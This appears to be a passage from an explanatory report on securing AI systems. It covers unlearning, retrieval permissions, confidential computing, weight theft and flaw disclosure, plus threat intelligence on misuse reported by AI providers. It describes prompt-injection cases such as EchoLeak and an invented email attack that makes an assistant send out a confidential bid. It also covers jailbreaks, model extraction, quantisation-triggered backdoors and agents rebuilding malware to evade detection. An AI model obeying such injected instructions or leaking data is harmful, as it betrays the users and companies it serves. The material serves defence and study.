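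The only sure method is to retrain the model without her tickets. For a small fraud detection model this may take an hour, but for a large LLM it could cost many millions of dollars. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. But each model is trained on less data, which can make the answers worse, and the developer has to choose this design before training starts.

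Other methods briefly train the finished model further so that it stops giving the unwanted answer. These take much less computation, but the information may still be in the model. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested several of them and then quantised the models, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Before quantisation, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Afterwards, they kept 83%. Quantisation is routine, so an operator could restore deleted information by accident. Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can also exploit quantisation by designing a model whose bad behaviour appears only after someone quantises it.

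The web shop can avoid much of the problem by keeping customers' details out of the training data and letting the assistant look them up when needed. If it must train on personal records, it should note which version of the data it used for each model, so it can leave out deleted records the next time it trains.

### Permission checks at retrieval

When an assistant looks up files at run time, each file's access rules can still apply. Most systems first copy the files into an index. They split each file into passages and turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers used to find text with a similar meaning. The index must also include each file's permissions. When the sales manager asks a question, the harness should search with her permissions and drop every passage she isn't allowed to read before it builds the prompt. Checking the answer afterwards is much less reliable, because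 the model may have combined permitted and forbidden passages.

This check is only as good as the permissions it uses. In many companies, years of careless sharing have left private files open to all staff, who never noticed because they didn't know where to look. But an assistant can find a salary list in seconds. Permissions in the index can also be out of date. If the index updates every night, someone who lost access to a project in the morning can still get answers about it that afternoon.

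An index that stores embeddings of files needs as much protection as the files. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could reconstruct 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings. Permission checks don't stop attackers from stealing data through prompt injection, because the model retrieves files that the victim is allowed to read.

An AI assistant's answer is a new text with no classification label. The NSA and its partners recommend giving it the same classification as the input. This is simple and safe, but an answer that draws on fifty files will get the strictest label among them, even if it uses only a phone number from the one confidential file. Staff who keep finding harmless answers marked confidential will probably start to ignore the label.

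### What goes into prompts

Staff also give data away. An engineer who wants help with a calculation may paste an unreleased bridge design into a public chatbot. The provider may then store the conversation, let its staff read it when investigating abuse, or train a later model on it. The firm can instead buy a business service whose contract bars training on its data and sets a date for deletion. It can also use masking software, which replaces names and account numbers with placeholders before the prompt leaves the firm, then restores them in the reply. Masking works well for details with a regular format, but it can't hide a client who is recognisable from the description of the bridge.

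A court can require a provider to keep data beyond its usual retention limits. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied for several months and covered many users with no connection to the case. Such an order can't cover data that a company never sends to the provider. A company's own records of prompts need as much care as the prompts it sends, since they contain the same secrets.

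The standing instructions in a prompt also need protection, but they are hard to keep private because users often get the model to repeat them. Developers should therefore keep passwords and other secrets out of them and assume that customers will eventually read the rest.

### Encryption during computation

Conventional encryption protects data on a disk and on its way across a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. While a model runs, someone who controls the machine may therefore be able to copy both the prompt and the weights from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this:

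1. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that the machine's administrator can't read.
2. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
4. If they match, the owner's server sends the key that decrypts the weights. A customer can make the same check before sending a prompt.

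This protects a model's owner from a dishonest or hacked cloud provider. It doesn't help if the approved program has a flaw that leaks data, because the hash only shows which program is running. The owner also has to trust the chip maker. TEE.fail, an attack demonstrated in 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to read memory traffic and recover signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so guards and locked cabinets still matter.

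Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. The top choice was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. This suggests that the group doubted companies could keep state attackers out on their own.

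### Theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the think tank RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop, which have become the most widely used scale for securing weights.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
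| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND advised developers to keep the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, cut the number of people with access, watch for insiders and use confidential computing. It expected them to need help from national security agencies to reach the top level. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security-level scale in its 2025 safety framework, which recommends levels from about SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. The scale lets a company state a goal that outsiders can understand, but it describes the attackers the company aims to stop and can't prove that its defences would stop them.

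The scale also ranks human attackers. Gekker and colleagues' group wanted threat models for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on, and ranked developing these models fifth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker's co-authors Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav also worked on the RAND report. Lahav co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could increase demand for such services.

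Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them is a useful defence against theft. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each weight needs one byte. At 10 megabits per second, copying the whole file takes about nine days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. An attacker could compress the weights or spread the copying over months, so the developer also has to look for small, steady transfers.

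Most companies don't own model weights that a spy would want, but they do download other people's. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The files used a format that can run code when a program opens them, and similar files were still turning up a year later. A company can protect itself from such files by using formats that store only numbers, turning on its software's safe loading mode and opening new models on an isolated machine first. Signatures show that a file came from its stated publisher, but the publisher may not know that the model contains a backdoor. The NSA and its partners advise customers to ask for certification that a model's training data included nothing known to be compromised. A supplier that hadn't discovered the poisoning could honestly certify any of the backdoored models described above.

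Even if the weights stay secret, an attacker can use a model's answers to ordinary queries to build a copy, which is called model extraction. The copy usually reproduces only part of what the original can do. Developers can make extraction harder by limiting the number of queries, withholding the probabilities behind each answer and closing accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk. They can't stop it completely, because an attacker's queries may look just like a large customer's, and every useful answer reveals something about the model.

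## Finding, rating and fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems

Suppose the web shop gets two reports about its assistant. The first is that the software on the server running the model has a known flaw. The second is that the assistant sometimes approves a refund it should refuse if the customer asks in verse. An engineer can install a new version of the server software and scan it again within a few hours. But nobody can guarantee that a new version of the model will be free of the second flaw, and the engineer may be unable to reproduce it.

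Security teams usually handle a flaw in seven steps. All seven work for flaws in the software around a model, but several are poorly suited to flaws in what the model has learned.

| Step | Flaw in the surrounding software | Flaw in learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Compare versions with lists of known flaws; test the code | Try many attacks |
| Confirm | Repeat the attack once or twice | Repeat it many times and count the successes |
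| Identify | Product, version and CVE number | Model, version, settings and means of access; often no CVE number |
| Rate | Standard severity score | Standard score, plus how often the attack works and what the system can do |
| Fix | Change the code | Retrain the model, filter its input or restrict its tools |
| Verify | Run the same test again | Estimate how often attacks still succeed |
| Disclose | Publish when the patch is ready | Decide what to publish while the weakness remains |

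### Finding and confirming a flaw

Scanners often misread the irregular version numbers of AI software. Yang and colleagues cite llama.cpp, a program that runs models on people's own machines and numbers its builds in the form b7824, and other projects that label their newest version "latest". A scanner built for numbers like 2.3.1 can't tell whether such labels fall within the range of affected versions, so it may miss a flaw or report one that isn't there. Tencent's scanner marks each finding as verified, based on the version number, or inferred, so a team can check the weaker findings before taking a server offline.

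To find a flaw in an agent's behaviour, a tester has to talk to it. These conversations cost money, and the provider may limit their number, so the Tencent tool has rules for when to try harder and when to stop. It also uses canary tokens, unique strings that have no other reason to appear. If one turns up where it shouldn't, the attack has clearly worked. Harmful text is harder to judge, so the tool uses another model to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. That model can make mistakes, so a person should read a sample of its verdicts.

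Confirming a vulnerability report takes more work for AI systems than for ordinary software. If an attack works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing, and may close a valid report. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts and how many succeeded. It also needs to identify the system precisely. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers say they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box.

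### Fixing a flaw nobody can locate

A model's developer can train it further on examples of the attack, though the results are uncertain, as described above. A company that rents the model mostly has to change the system around it. At the web shop, a 50-euro limit in the refund tool's own code would also stop the request when it is written in verse.

Sinha and colleagues point out that developers who publish a model's weights can't mitigate a flaw after release, because people keep the copies they downloaded. Old versions of conventional software also stay in use, but their users generally want flaws fixed, whereas someone who uses a model to write malware may prefer a version that can still be jailbroken.

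### How many tests are enough

Suppose the developer retrains the web shop's model, and a tester then asks for the forbidden refund in verse 300 times without success. The attack may still work occasionally. If it worked 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about 5%, and at higher rates it would be lower still. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is no more than about 1%. The exact upper bound, p, comes from

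$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.0099$$

This is an example of the rule of three. After n independent tries with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n.

A 1% success rate sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1 - (1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

So after 300 clean tests, the shop still can't rule out a 63% chance that a customer who tries 100 times gets the refund. The true chance may be much lower, but showing this takes many more tests. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester needs about 5,800 failed attacks in a row. Limiting the attacker's tries often takes less work. If the shop blocks an account after five refused refunds, an attack with a 1% success rate per try has about a 5% chance of working, provided the customer can't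 keep opening new accounts.

Grading errors also affect estimates of the attack success rate. If the grading software detects only 80% of successful attacks, 300 attempts with no detected success give an upper bound of about 1.25% rather than 1%.

Both calculations assume that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true when an attacker adapts. Such an attacker reads each refusal, drops the wording that failed and builds on whatever got further, so their hundredth try is likely to be better than their first. The tester's measured success rate is also an average over the wordings they happened to choose, while an attacker needs only one wording that works.

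For example, suppose one in a thousand possible wordings works every time and the rest never work. A tester who picks 300 at random has a 74% chance of missing all the successful ones. The average success rate is only 0.1%, well within the tester's bound, but an attacker who finds a successful wording can keep using it or sell it.

A better test gives skilled people, or software that generates attacks, time to adapt to the repaired system. The testers then report the best attack they found and how much effort it took. They should include attacks that the developer didn't use in training, in case the model has learned to refuse only the ones it was trained on. Even then, they can't put an upper bound on what attackers can achieve, because nobody can randomly sample future attackers. Any result applies only to the version they tested, so the shop needs to test again when its provider changes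 the model.

### EchoLeak

The existing system can still handle some attacks on a model's behaviour. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak confidential data by sending an email, without the victim clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a fairly ordinary disclosure. The researchers told Microsoft about the flaw privately in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory and the researchers published their findings. Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that the number CVE-2025-32711 was reserved on 9 April.

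The process worked because Microsoft owned the product and the harm, a loss of confidentiality, was familiar. The attack also depended on gaps in several safeguards around the model, so Microsoft could block the attack without solving prompt injection as a whole.

The catalogue entry fits less well. It gives a dash instead of a version number because customers don't choose which version of the hosted service they run. For them, the entry describes a past risk and leaves them nothing to fix. The weakness has also been reclassified. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it as CWE-77, command injection, while the current record lists it as CWE-74, a broader injection category. Both categories cover failures to neutralise special elements, such as a quotation mark that ends a value in SQL, but an instruction in plain English may have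 none. CWE has had a category for LLM prompting, CWE-1427, since 2024, but Microsoft's entry doesn't use it.

### Classes and instances

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but Copilot had more flaws of the same kind. In October 2025 the company published CVE-2025-59252, which GCVE (2025) lists as command injection in the Word version of Copilot. Another, CVE-2026-26133, followed in March 2026. Its description in STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) matches EchoLeak's word for word.

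Sinha and colleagues propose recording this pattern by treating an unpatchable weakness as a class, as CWE does, and each particular way of exploiting it as an instance, as CVE does. Conventional security already treats SQL injection this way, with one CWE entry and thousands of CVE entries. A company can close an instance once it has blocked that attack on that product, while the class stays open. Microsoft can then truthfully say it has fixed EchoLeak without suggesting that Copilot is now immune to prompt injection.

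It is hard to decide what counts as a single vulnerability in an AI system. Under CVE's rules, two flaws generally get separate numbers if someone can fix one without fixing the other. That works for EchoLeak, because Microsoft could repair particular safeguards, but it works badly for a jailbreak that exists only in the model's learned behaviour, since retraining may stop hundreds of wordings of the attack at once and leave others untouched. If every wording got its own number, the catalogue would fill with entries useless to defenders. It would be more useful to define a vulnerability by the product, the safeguard that failed and the resulting harm, and to keep the wordings as test cases.

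A class of vulnerabilities that can't be patched also complicates disclosure. Researchers often give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish, assuming that a patch will make publication fairly safe. The longer deadlines that Sinha and colleagues suggest for unpatchable flaws help only if someone uses the extra time to limit the damage. Researchers can publish these weaknesses and advice on safer designs early, but hold back working examples until the affected companies have restricted their tools.

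### What a severity score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to score vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Its base score measures a flaw's technical severity, not the risk to a particular organisation.

Even for EchoLeak, experts applied CVSS differently. GCVE's record includes a score of 9.3, or critical, from Microsoft and one of 7.5, or high, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. They agreed on most of the questions:

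| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone attack over a network? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the attack complicated? | No | No |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | No |
| Does the victim have to do anything? | No | No |
| Does the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
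| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The question about spread accounts for most of the gap. Changing that answer alone would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6. Whether harm spreads is hard to judge for an assistant because it depends on whether the mail and files that Copilot reads count as part of Copilot. The March 2026 flaw had an identical description but scored 7.1, because Microsoft judged that the victim had to take some action and that the harm didn't spread.

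CVSS also has no metric for an attack's success rate. Its guidance describes a low-complexity attack as one that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully, which doesn't fit an attack that works 4% of the time. And CVSS can give a jailbreak a score of zero. If a user gets malicious code from a chatbot and runs it elsewhere, the chatbot's owner may have lost no confidentiality, integrity or availability, however much damage the code does.

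Another common measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026, EchoLeak's score was about 7%, higher than the scores of roughly 94% of flaws. Microsoft had removed the flaw from its servers 18 months earlier, so a company that ranked its work by EPSS would prioritize a flaw that it couldn't patch and that was already fixed.

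OWASP is developing a supplement for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) lists autonomy, unpredictable output, use of tools and changing identity among the factors AIVSS considers. The project published version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). This version adjusts a CVSS 4.0 score using ten factors that could make a flaw in an agent more harmful and another for the defences in place. OWASP intends the result to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

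This could help the web shop compare an assistant that drafts replies for staff with one that issues refunds overnight without supervision. But the CVSS score may already reflect some of the difference, since a flaw can do more harm when the assistant can move money. Counting the tools again as a separate factor could exaggerate the risk.

OWASP also warns about the arithmetic, because the ratings are ordinal. They rank things without showing how far apart they are. An agent rated 1 for autonomy is more autonomous than one rated 0.5, but not necessarily twice as autonomous, so multiplying the ratings gives a number that looks more precise than it is. For now, a team would probably learn more from a CVSS score alongside the measured success rate and a list of what the agent can do unsupervised.

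### Which flaws companies accept

A researcher also needs a company that will accept the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. The companies came from lists by the research firm Gartner, excluding those that merely put a chatbot on their website. Of the 264, 168 had some way to report a vulnerability, and 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities specifically. The study also traced how those 48 companies' policies had changed since 2018.

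In all, 40% of the companies paid for reports, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel. The policies that mentioned AI were fairly consistent about familiar kinds of harm, but much less so about what models say:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
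| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies gave several reasons for excluding a flaw. Eight wanted evidence of a security impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five mentioned results that people couldn't reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible.

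These reasons justify withholding payment more than they justify ignoring reports. A company that paid for every jailbreak could face an endless supply of them, but it still needs to know which ones work. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI reports to a separate channel that offered no reward. Anthropic went further and expanded its bounty programme to cover flaws in its model's safeguards. Researchers' reports are more likely to be in scope if they describe the harm as well as the technique, for example "The assistant showed me another customer's orders" rather than just "I jailbroke the assistant".

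Piao and colleagues sort the companies into 46 that clarify their position on AI flaws, 115 that are silent and 103 that are restrictive. "Restrictive" is a little misleading, since only seven of the 103 explicitly refused AI reports, while the other 96 had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Silence doesn't necessarily mean refusal either. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, had patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, even though its policy didn't mention AI.

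The numbers for particular flaws are small. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks, for example, is based on 3 mentions out of 11. Some dates also look doubtful, since the study lists Asana as accepting prompt injection in 2020, two years before the attack was named. Still, the gap between the policies and public complaints about AI is wide. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents involving these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident database probably exaggerates the gap because it relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quiet data leak.

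### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and more than 30 others made three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The first was a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with rules of conduct for researchers. The second was that companies accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue people who test in good faith (a "safe harbour"). The third was shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

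In the follow-up, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases, and found that existing practice was far from this. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for security researchers had 7 fields, while MITRE's had 53. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw, so a researcher who wants to warn five companies has to find and fill in five forms.

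They built FLARE-AI to replace that work with one form. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and stops, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. For other flaws, the form requires only six fields, with up to 30 for people who can give more detail. It then produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to chosen developers, coordinators and databases. By default the system keeps no copy, so it doesn't build up a store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

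Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the system, which is encouraging, but this doesn't oblige them to fix the problems reported. There are no results yet on whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs.

Safe harbours are also still uncommon. Piao and colleagues found one in about two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. In total, that is roughly 54 of the 264 companies. They collected the policies by August 2025, too soon after the March proposals to measure their effect.

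FLARE-AI could ease the disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability, because it accepts reports of any flaw and sorts them afterwards. Researchers no longer have to guess which department handles hallucinations, for example. But easier reporting will also give companies more reports to deal with, including weak ones as well as good ones.

### Gold Eagle and flaws that AI finds

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI helps to find. Although its vocabulary is similar to FLARE-AI's, Gold Eagle covers software vulnerabilities discovered by AI, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, whereas FLARE-AI handles flaws in AI systems. The vulnerabilities Gold Eagle covers could be in software that contains no AI model, such as a bank's payment system or a utility's control software.

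The US government created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse because AI can now find flaws faster than people can process them. Gold Eagle should keep organisations from duplicating each other's work in scanning for and fixing flaws, according to a White House official cited in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. It takes in reports, checks that they are valid and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the usual disclosure standards then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

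Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the programme can't order a company to repair anything. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that the main legal protections for companies that share vulnerability information were authorised only until 30 September 2026. A list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to an attacker, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at the launch that the administration hadn't said how it would protect the sensitive data involved. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

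Gold Eagle could handle the flaw in the web shop's server software if an AI tool had found it. It would be poorly suited to the refund request in verse, because there is no patch to distribute. The two kinds of report may still compete for attention, because VINCE belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose coordination centre also takes reports about AI systems. If the centre receives thousands of valid reports about ordinary software from AI tools, a flaw in an AI system that takes 300 tests to check may have to wait.

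## Threat intelligence about attacks on and through AI

The web shop can't fix every flaw at once, so it helps to know which ones attackers are using. Threat intelligence analysts find this out, mostly from other victims. They have good ways of sharing information about attacks on ordinary software, but these rely on traces that take an attacker some effort to change, and an attack made of words leaves few such traces.

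### What analysts pass on

Suppose a bank finds malware on a clerk's computer. Its analysts record the file's hash, the address of the server the malware contacted and the sender of the email that delivered it. They write these up in STIX, a standard format in which each indicator has a search pattern, a start date and an optional expiry date. A companion standard, TAXII, defines how servers at different organisations exchange these records. A colour label on each record shows how far recipients may pass it on, from red (no further) to clear (to anyone). Within minutes, software at a hundred other banks can search for the same hash and address.

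STIX records can also describe an attacker's methods, which stay useful for longer because they are harder to change. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked clues by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders act on them, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. Hashes are at the bottom, because changing one byte of a file changes its hash. Replacing a tool may take weeks of programming, and learning a new way of working takes longer.

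The wording of a hostile prompt belongs at the bottom too, since an attacker can easily rephrase it. In one way it is a worse clue than a hash, because a known malicious file is malicious wherever it turns up, while "send me the latest bridge bid" is an ordinary request when the sales manager types it. Useful intelligence about an attack on an AI system therefore has to describe the attacker's goal, the technique, and the sequence of events that followed. Hostile prompts are still worth collecting, because testers can try them on their own systems.

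AI is also making it easier for attackers to rebuild malware once it has been detected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders can produce them, "at least in theory".

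But a rebuilt file still has to do what the attacker needs. For example, some of this group's malware stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates, so defenders can look for computers that have stopped updating, whatever the malware's hash.

### One record in two forms

The engineering firm that lost its bridge bid might have had a warning from a rival that suffered a similar attack in the spring. The rival's analysts could have written up the attack in either of these ways (all details are invented):

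| | Conventional record | Record for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Malicious email to sales staff on 14 April | Hidden text in an email caused an assistant to send out a confidential bid |
| Who is at risk | Anyone who gets mail from this sender | Any company whose assistant can read outside mail, search private files and send mail in one session |
| Attacker's aim | Data theft | A competitor's prices before a tender closes |
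| What to search for | Sender orders@girder-supply.example; server 203.0.113.24; subject "Updated price list" | A user asks for a summary; the assistant reads outside mail, opens a file the user didn't mention and emails it to a new address |
| What the attacker can easily change | Not recorded | Sender, wording and the way of hiding the text |
| Success rate | Not recorded | 3 of 20 repeat tests, with the assistant's version and settings |
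| What to do | Block the sender and server; search old mail | Require approval for mail to new addresses; send a copy of the message to a test account |
| Removed before sharing | Names of staff | Names, the bid, and the rest of the user's conversation |

The record for AI systems would still apply if the stranger used a new address, but it takes more work to use. STIX can express that one event followed another, but its designers had files and network traffic in mind, not an assistant's tool calls. Each company's harness also records those calls differently, so an analyst has to read the description and write a search from it.

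The search would also return innocent sessions. A manager might ask the assistant to summarize her mail and then to send a brochure to a new client. An analyst needs to see what she requested to tell her session from an attack. The conventional record is still worth sending, because it takes seconds to use and may help find other copies of the same message.

### AI as the target and AI as the tool

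In the email incident, the attacker targeted an AI system. In other cases, an attacker uses AI against someone else, such as a bank whose computers run no AI. The engineering firm can see what the assistant did from its harness's records, but the bank's logs may look like those of any other break-in, and only the company that runs the attacker's model may know that AI was involved.

Reports of state hackers attacking AI systems are rarer than reports of state hackers using them. Google saw no government-backed groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products in late 2025, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. It did see companies and researchers try to extract its Gemini model, and it blocked more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy how Gemini reasons. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek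 of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic competes with both, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation.

Criminals are more interested in API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a provider's models. Anthropic explains that a thief can sell a stolen key or run attacks at the owner's expense. The thief can also hide behind the owner's name.

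One Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 (for Generative Threat Group, its label for people who abuse AI), had previously broken into hotel booking platforms. The attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that made it reveal the vendor's keys for several providers' models, then used those keys in further attacks. A later campaign from the same infrastructure targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using much the same method each time. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but, according to Anthropic, never got it.

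The case shows AI as both target and tool, and it shows that information about attacks has to be shared quickly. If the first target had sent the later ones a description of the method within hours, it would have helped them. An industry group that circulated the description the following week would have been too late for all of them.

### What a provider can see

Investigators of an ordinary break-in usually work afterwards from what the attacker left behind. When an attacker works inside an AI service, a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic may have the attacker's instructions and files, and it can also close the account.

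An AI provider sometimes has evidence of an attack that nobody else has. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write part of its code. That code then runs further malware in memory, without leaving the usual traces on the victim's disk. An investigator at the victim's company may find very little, but the request for the code went to Google. Google hadn't linked HONESTCUE to any attack and thought one person or a small group was testing it.

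A provider can also learn a great deal about attackers that victims could hardly work out from their own logs. Anthropic investigated an espionage operation that targeted about fifty organisations and concluded that its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

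A provider can see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. No provider can see what an attacker does with a downloaded model on a private computer. A provider that bans an attacker also loses sight of them, and they may move to another company's model.

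Stolen keys also make attacks harder for a provider to see. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media in 2026 rotated through stolen keys, so the attack traffic was mixed with the traffic of the keys' owners. The provider can't just ban the account behind a stolen key, because it belongs to a victim.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. The report is therefore good evidence of what attackers can do with AI, but not of how many are doing it.

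### GTG-1002 and the missing indicators

The best-known case reported by an AI provider is GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had told Claude that they were testing defences for a security company, so many requests could pass as legitimate individually, though the intent was clearer from the whole sequence.

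Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, told the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic also said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained how it reached that conclusion and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it.

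Many security practitioners were unimpressed by the report. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing detections already covered the techniques. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer, according to its story in the AI Incident Database.

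Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the public. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, shared some of the concerns about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

Klein's answer addresses only part of the complaint. Sharing indicators privately can help the companies that receive them find an attacker, but publishing them also lets outsiders test a provider's claims. If Anthropic had published the attackers' server addresses, other researchers could have compared them with those of known Chinese groups and confirmed or disputed the attribution. Companies that didn't receive the indicators privately could also have searched their logs, in case the same attackers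 had reached them without using Claude.

Beaumont's point about existing detections also makes the case less alarming if the attackers used standard tools, because a company with good monitoring then had a fair chance of noticing them. SC Media took the "handful" of successful break-ins to mean 10% to 17% of the targets, and suggested that either the defences had worked or the AI-driven approach had serious limits. Outsiders couldn't tell which without technical details.

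### Provider cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report gave outsiders more information they could use. It lists indicators for several cases, including addresses that attackers' traffic came from. It also names the malware used by GTG-20006, the Russian group that rebuilt its tools automatically. Anthropic saw this group work on nearly every stage of its operations, from listing targets to sorting stolen data. The company identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

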